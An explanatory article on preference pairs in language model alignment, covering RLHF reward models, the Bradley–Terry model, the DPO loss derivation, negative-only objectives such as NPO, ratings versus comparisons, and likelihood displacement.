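# Preference pairs in language model alignment, and objectives that train on undesirable responses alone

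## What preference pairs are and where they came from

A preference pair, which some papers call a contrastive pair, consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. The better one is called the preferred response and the other the rejected response. Developers use these pairs in alignment, the effort to make a language model behave as people want. The two best-known alignment methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), both use them as training data.

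Other methods train without preferred responses. They use negative examples, which are responses that someone has marked as undesirable without showing what the model should have produced instead. A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and a negative-only objective is a loss whose only labelled data are negative examples.

### Response probability, fine-tuning and the reference model

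A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers, one for each token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is its length in tokens and $\pi$ is the model (often called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning). Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 after "The sky is", and then gives the full stop a probability of 0.5. The response "blue." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Long responses have very small probabilities, because each token multiplies the total by another number below one, so researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible responses to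 a prompt add up to one, so making one response less likely makes at least one other more likely.

Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. Each step computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Pretraining repeats this step on a huge body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set. The simplest form of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, uses a collection of prompts paired with good responses and minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collection. This loss depends only on the probabilities of the good responses and falls as they rise.

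Training a model to imitate example responses works well, up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argues that the loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards the model for imitating every example, including poor ones. This training also provides no feedback on the model's own responses, so that feedback has to be added.

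Training on feedback can push a model a long way from where it began, so researchers keep a reference model to measure against: a frozen copy, usually from just before the training in question. For a single response the measure is the log-ratio,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The log-ratio is zero if training has left the response's probability alone, and about −0.69 if training has halved it. Averaging the log-ratio over responses that the trained model itself produces gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the whole model has moved:

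$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The divergence averages the log-ratio over the trained model's responses, so a response that model rarely produces contributes little. As the second response's probability approaches zero, the divergence rises only to about 0.69, even though that response's log-ratio goes to minus infinity.

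RLHF penalizes the divergence by subtracting the log-ratio, multiplied by a constant β (beta), from the score of each response. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the scoring network was trained on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) relied on it more in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In some of their tasks, people judged only the style of a text, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. So even with human comparisons, part of what made a response good came from the reference model rather than the labels.

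### One pair and one negative example

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, maintains a software library for this sort of training. The examples in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a page of the library's documentation, are about as simple as such data can be:

| Kind of record | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | What color is the sky? | "It is blue." | preferred |
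| | | "It is green." | rejected |
| Negative example | What color is the sky? | "It is green." | undesirable |

The negative example shows that green is wrong, but not that blue is right. A human reader supplies "blue" without noticing, and a pretrained model may well do the same, but nothing in the record favours "It is blue." over "It is red." or a string of nonsense. With open-ended requests, even a human reader can't tell from a bad response what a good one would be. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Someone who saw only the first poem, marked with a thumbs-down, would learn very little about what to write instead.

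One limitation of preference pairs is that their labels are relative. "Rejected" means only worse than the other response, so a rejected poem may be excellent and a preferred one may be dreadful. A negative example, by contrast, is a single response judged bad in absolute terms. The two kinds of label are easy to confuse because any pair can be split into a "good" record and a "bad" record, and a Hugging Face library includes a function that does this. The result is unpaired feedback, meaning good or bad labels on single responses that are not matched by prompt. The split adds a claim to the data, because the person who compared the responses never said that the rejected one was bad. The library has no function for the reverse conversion, and it is hard to see how it could, since each pair would be missing its second response.

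### From video clips to chatbots

Learning from comparisons came to language models from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without writing a reward by hand. They showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network on the answers to predict a reward, and trained the program to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

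Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Their labelers picked the best of four responses, so the first well-known use of comparisons on a large language model did not strictly involve pairs. After training on 5,000 of these choices for the style tasks, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used true pairs, gathering about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

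*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. The InstructGPT models first went through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then learned from human rankings of several outputs for each prompt. Labelers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, and RLHF became the standard approach.

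In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removed both the separate scoring network and the reinforcement learning and trained the language model directly on the pairs. By Lambert's account, DPO produced no clearly influential models until that autumn, when developers found that it worked much better at a lower learning rate (a smaller step size in training).

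The use of negative examples alone came from the related problem of unlearning, which means training a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a private person's details or a copyrighted book. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

An item in the forget set is a negative example with no preferred alternative, since a person who wants their address removed from a model has no reason to supply a replacement. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each item as the losing half of a pair with no winner, and drops the winner's term from the DPO loss. The result, NPO, is the best-known negative-only objective. It suits unlearning, where the model only has to stop producing something and otherwise behave as before. DPO was made for the larger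 goal of alignment, which generally requires the model to produce good responses.

### The sense in which pairs were required

Descriptions of this history often say that DPO needed pairs and that NPO removed the requirement. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, puts it in roughly those words. This is correct as a statement about the losses. The scoring network in RLHF usually learns through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. The DPO loss likewise contains the difference between two log-ratios, so it cannot be computed from a single response.

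The requirement carries over into software. In Hugging Face's library, the tools that train DPO models and scoring networks both expect pairs. Every training example described in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the guide to the company's own fine-tuning service, contains a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred one. (OpenAI has since closed the service to new users, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.)

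Learning from feedback does not require pairs in general, though. Supervised fine-tuning needs no rejected response, and in reinforcement learning, a system called TAMER learned from human scores on single actions years before 2017. Christiano and colleagues knew of that work and chose comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than scores and they were just as useful for learning. Ziegler and colleagues also reported that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Researchers chose comparisons because people could give them reliably, then wrote losses to suit them, which is why those losses need two responses.

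Penalties on single bad outputs are also older than DPO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to cure language models of repeating themselves. When their ordinary model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the usual loss at each step:

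$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary training on the correct next token $x_t$, given the text before it, $x_{<t}$. The second term, weighted by α, sums a penalty over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of unwanted tokens, and each token's penalty grows with the probability that the model gives it. An unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The unwanted tokens don't need human labels. In the basic version, they are the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. In a second version, the model writes a continuation and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases.

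Unlikelihood training, introduced four years before DPO, used a loss that lowered the probability of particular outputs without comparing them with others. Welleck and colleagues mention work by He and Glass, also from 2019, that used "negative training" to stop dialogue models from giving generic or malicious replies. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces related ideas back to classifiers that learned from labels of the form "this is not a cat". Welleck and colleagues mixed the unlikelihood penalty with ordinary training throughout, so the model always had real text to imitate and never trained on bad outputs alone.

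Rafailov and colleagues later used the name "unlikelihood" for a cruder objective, which they tested as a baseline against DPO. It raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Training can keep lowering a log-probability indefinitely, whereas the 2019 penalty approaches a minimum of zero as the unwanted token becomes improbable. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the baseline model produced the word "when" dozens of times in a row, which Rafailov and colleagues attributed to the unconstrained minimisation of the rejected response's log-probability. The model became incoherent even though its training data included preferred responses. DPO trains on the same kind of pairs but avoided this collapse because of how its loss combines the two responses.

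## How RLHF learns a reward from pairs

RLHF scores responses with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. InstructGPT is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues described in detail each step of training and using its reward model.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

The process began with a version of GPT-3 that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a labeler ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. Ranking is a quick way to collect pairs. If a labeler ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, which makes six pairs. In general, $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine give 36.

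Those 36 pairs overlap, since each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, matching its training data too closely and doing worse on new comparisons. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item. This also saved computing time, because the network could score each response once and reuse the score in every pair, needing nine evaluations instead of 36.

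The reward model started out as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and had the network output one number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter language model, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

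In the final step, the language model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can repeat this by comparing the improved model's responses and fitting a new reward model to those comparisons. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, however, used responses from the supervised models.

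### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model to comparisons, developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so reward models use a score $r$ and define the strength as $e^r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength then gives

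$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Researchers shorten this to $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters. With scores of 2 and 1, the strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the first item wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. With scores of 102 and 101, both strengths are $e^{100}$ times as large, but that factor cancels and the probability is still 73%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

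The reward model's loss comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. InstructGPT averaged this over all the pairs from a ranking. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead:

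| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force. This force is one minus the predicted chance that the preferred response wins, so it is 0.73 in the first row of the table and 0.05 in the last. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model still gets wrong.

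The same loss can handle ties. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good and counted that answer as half a win for each, so the loss was lowest when the two scores were equal. They discarded a pair if the person said the clips could not be compared.

### Why a lone response has no likelihood

The Bradley–Terry model assigns a probability to one response being preferred over another. A record that contains only the response "It is green." and the label "undesirable" contains no comparison, so the model does not define a probability for it, and maximum likelihood estimation cannot use it.

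Replacing the missing score with a fixed number, such as zero, gives a valid probability, $\sigma(-r)$, that the response loses. But this makes zero the boundary between good and bad responses, and comparisons contain no information about where that boundary lies. The result is an ordinary classifier that sorts single responses into two groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models as reward models on two public datasets, although it measured quality with an existing reward model instead of human judgments.

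The comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model also left its zero point undefined, because adding a constant to every score does not change the loss. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point using single good responses rather than pairs. They shifted all the scores so that the demonstrations written by labelers averaged zero.

Shifting every score by the same constant doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if every response to one prompt gained five points and every response to another lost five. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard test, and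 concluded that such scores are meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. A developer could use the model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to select answers to different prompts using a fixed minimum score.

### Reinforcement learning scores one response at a time

Once the reward model is ready, the pairs have done their job. For each prompt in the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes a response, receives one number and moves on. Training maximises the average of

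$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is the response's score minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a response scores 1.5, its log-ratio is 4 and β is 0.1, the result is 1.1. There is no rejected response anywhere in the expression. Points added to every response to a prompt make no difference to which behaviour is best, so the arbitrary offsets left by the Bradley–Terry loss do little harm here. (The main InstructGPT models also kept training on ordinary pretraining text during this step, to limit the loss of ability on standard language tests.)

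RLHF needs pairs because of how it learns the reward. The reinforcement learning itself does not use them, and PPO would run equally well on a reward from another source, such as a human rating or a program that checks answers to maths problems.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms compare responses without needing labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues trained their best chat model with a version of REINFORCE that samples four responses to each prompt and subtracts the average score of the other three from each response's score. A response that scores 2 becomes more likely if the others average 1 and less likely if they average 3. The reward model supplies these scores, so nobody has to judge the new responses.

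### Comparisons and ratings

If reinforcement learning needs only a number, developers could ask people to rate each answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, explains the appeal of comparisons partly by noting that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That is a strong reason to collect judgements instead of demonstrations, but it doesn't favour comparisons over ratings, because a rating is also a judgement.

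Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater gives two summaries a 2 and a 3, while a generous rater gives the same summaries a 4 and a 5. They agree about which summary is better and by how much. But if each rater saw different summaries, a reward model trained on the raw numbers would learn that the generous rater's worst summary was better than the strict rater's best. Comparing only responses rated by the same person removes this problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used this approach for a reward model that judges research hypotheses. It converted the scientists' ratings into pairs, each drawn from one scientist's set of five hypotheses.

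Comparisons can also pick up differences that are too small for a rating scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses from 0 to 4 and then choose between them. The strength of the preference correlated closely with the gap in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. Because their labels are only relative, Wang and colleagues had to add a "neither response is valid" option for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, and they excluded those answers from training. Many developers also discard how much better the preferred response is. In Anthropic's early work, according to Lambert, labelers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred. Comparisons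 can also be biased. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they had read the second more recently, or because stronger models had written more of the second responses.

Labelers could also give absolute ratings. Ouyang and colleagues, whose project popularized rankings, had labelers rate outputs from 1 to 7 when evaluating the finished models.

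### Reward models trained on ratings

A rating-based reward model is simpler to describe. If a person gave response $y$ the rating $s$, the loss is the squared error,

$$\bigl(r_\theta(x, y) - s\bigr)^2.$$

If a reward model predicts 2.2 for a response rated 3, the squared-error loss is 0.64. Computing this loss requires only one response, and the rating scale sets the zero point. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful". A negative example can be included as a response with a low rating.

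For years nobody could say whether ratings or purpose-made comparisons worked better, because no public dataset had both for the same responses. Wang and colleagues collected both and trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher.

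| Training method | Labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry loss | Which response is better | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | Which is better, and by how much | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by preference strength | Which is better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| The same multiplied loss, starting from the rating-trained model | Ratings and comparisons | 93.7 |

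The margin version subtracts the strength of the preference inside the sigmoid, which pushes the model toward a bigger gap in score when the preference is strong. Meta used a loss of this kind for its Llama 2 models. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 2* of an online course that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits shrank at scale. The multiplied version leaves the sigmoid unchanged and weights a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one.

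The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to matter. RewardBench consists of pairs, so it ought to favour reward models trained on pairs, which makes the result for ratings more impressive. The best score came from using both kinds of label, and further adjusting that model's parameters raised it to 94.1. Pairs made from the old ratings were a poor substitute for real comparisons in Wang and colleagues' early experiments, so the two kinds of label seem to contain somewhat different information.

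Later work has not settled whether ratings or comparisons are better. The HelpSteer line moved towards comparisons when *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its conventional reward models with the multiplied Bradley–Terry loss. It also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. For image generation, the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) favoured ratings. It compared reward models trained on two datasets that covered the same visual qualities and differed only in the form of the labels. Reinforcement learning with the rating-based model gave better-looking images with fewer flaws, and ratings became the default for the final system. The report supports this finding with side-by-side images, which are weaker evidence than a measured score, and the result may not apply to text.

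In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They assume that numerical scores already exist and ask whether a reward model should learn the scores themselves or the differences between them. In their analysis, a score has one part that depends on the response and another that depends only on the prompt, as when raters mark every answer to an unpleasant question harshly. Taking differences between scores for the same prompt cancels the prompt-only part. A model that learns the raw scores has to fit that part too, and if it can't, the error can distort its choice of response. But if most responses to a prompt are about equally good, the differences contain little information, and the model can learn more from the raw scores.

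Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts, with scores from three existing reward models instead of people. They trained simple scorers to choose among a language model's responses and measured how far each choice fell short of the best response. Learning from differences was reliably better once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses, and with 512 it reduced the shortfall by 10% to 24%. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses per prompt, far fewer than 64. Lee and colleagues also note that in Christiano and colleagues' original Atari experiments, neither learning from preferences nor learning from numerical returns was consistently better.

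### When one score per response is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number, or score, captures everything about a response that affects people's choices. Preferences must therefore be transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The model also determines how often A beats C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1, so the scores of A and C differ by about 2 and A must beat C about 88% of the time.

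Labelers' combined preferences can break this rule even when each labeler is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although two of the three labelers agree on each pair.

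Equal scores can also hide disagreement. If half the labelers strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one, the two answers get the same score, as they would if nobody had a preference. With a 60–40 split, the majority's answer scores about 0.4 higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards it for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues checked how well their reward models predicted new people's choices by training on four groups of labelers and testing on a fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices had been in the training data. The drop is small, but all the labelers were contractors who had passed the same screening test, so this is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the public's choices.

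In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, one of which is transitivity. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the same course that human preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of these axioms. These preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed and involve many qualities at once. Lambert still regards the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation, and the success of InstructGPT supports that view.

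Careless labels make the reward model underestimate how much better one response is than another. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and some users click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model such a user's choices as partway between careful judgement and a coin toss. If careful users would choose a response 73% of the time, users halfway to a coin toss choose it about 62% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices gives a reward gap of about 0.47 instead of 1. The better response still gets the higher reward, but the language model receives less additional reward for producing it.

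## Why the DPO loss needs both responses

RLHF uses pairs only to train the reward model, whereas DPO trains the language model on them directly. In DPO's derivation, the formula for a response's reward includes a term that is impractical to compute. This term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

### From rewards to probabilities

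Rafailov and colleagues began with the goal of RLHF's reinforcement learning step, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a model free to assign any probabilities, this problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

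$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The best model multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The products don't usually add up to one, so the formula divides them by their total, $Z(x)$.

Suppose "It is blue." and "It is green." are the only possible answers to the question about the sky. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The products are 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so $Z$ is 1.86 and the best probabilities are 73% and 27%. A smaller β reduces the influence of the reference model. At β = 0.1, the blue answer gets more than 99.99%.

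DPO uses this formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model's probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 and $\log Z$ is 0.62, so adding $\log Z$ to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. The same equation shows why $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective. Substituting the equation into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the model, minus β times the divergence between the model and $\pi_r$. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the model is identical to $\pi_r$.

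### The term that cancels

The sum in $Z(x)$ covers every possible response. The example had two, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{100}$ responses of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. The sum also depends on the reward of each response, which training is supposed to learn.

The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, the difference is

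$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. In the example, 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is the correct gap between the rewards, and the calculation did not use $Z$. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss from RLHF gives the DPO loss:

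$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\bigr), \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ is β times the preferred response's log-ratio, and $\hat r_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

The DPO loss for each pair depends on only four numbers, the log-probabilities of each response under both the trained model and the reference model. The language model doesn't have to generate any text during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarising and at answering single questions.

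With a single response, there is no second reward to subtract, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ stays in the formula. Subtracting the rewards of responses to two different prompts doesn't cancel the term either, because each prompt has its own $Z$.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that one can always shift the rewards for a prompt by a constant that makes $\log Z(x)$ zero, which leaves β times the log-ratio as the reward. As in a reward model, this shift doesn't affect comparisons between responses, but it does change the reward of a lone response. In the example, the rewards become 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0. A reward of zero now means that the response's probability should stay where the reference model put it. A loss for single bad responses could use zero as the boundary between good and bad, but the comparisons give no support for that choice.

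The preferred responses are sometimes also used to train DPO's reference model. DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that generated the responses. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\bigl(\hat r_l - \hat r_w\bigr)}_{\text{weight}}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Bigr].$$

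Since training moves against the gradient, each step raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. As with the reward model's loss, the weight is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It starts at 0.5, when both log-ratios are zero, and shrinks as the preferred response's log-ratio rises above the rejected one's. The unlikelihood baseline that ended up repeating "when" had no such weight, so it gave pairs that it had already separated as much weight as the others.

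The loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios and ignores their level. With β = 0.1, a common choice, these two outcomes are equally good:

| Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin (β × difference) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| −8 | −13 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the top row, the preferred response has become about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely. In the bottom row, both have become less likely, the preferred response by a factor of about 3,000 and the rejected one by about 440,000. The model in the bottom row will almost never write the response that people preferred, and the lost probability has gone to other responses, which nobody has judged.

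The case in the bottom row can occur even though every step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's down, because both pushes act on the same parameters. A change that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar preferred response.

### Likelihood displacement

Researchers saw preferred responses lose probability in many DPO runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the effect on test data as well as on the training pairs.

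Earlier explanations had pointed to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues reduced DPO to a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The preferred answer still lost at least 21 percentage points of probability at some stage in every run:

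| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the drop in the probability of "Yes" was harmless because that probability went to other spellings of "yes". But when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, answers with the opposite meaning often became more likely.

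Razin and colleagues traced this to the way a language model chooses tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and compares it with another list for each token, called the token's unembedding. A closer match gives the token a higher score and probability. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the unembeddings are (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1). A step of that size changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −4 and +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but if the three tokens started with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, they end with about 10%, 0.2% and 90%. The subtraction cancelled most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining direction pointed towards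 "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings across the preferred and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. Models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of displacement severity, and pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

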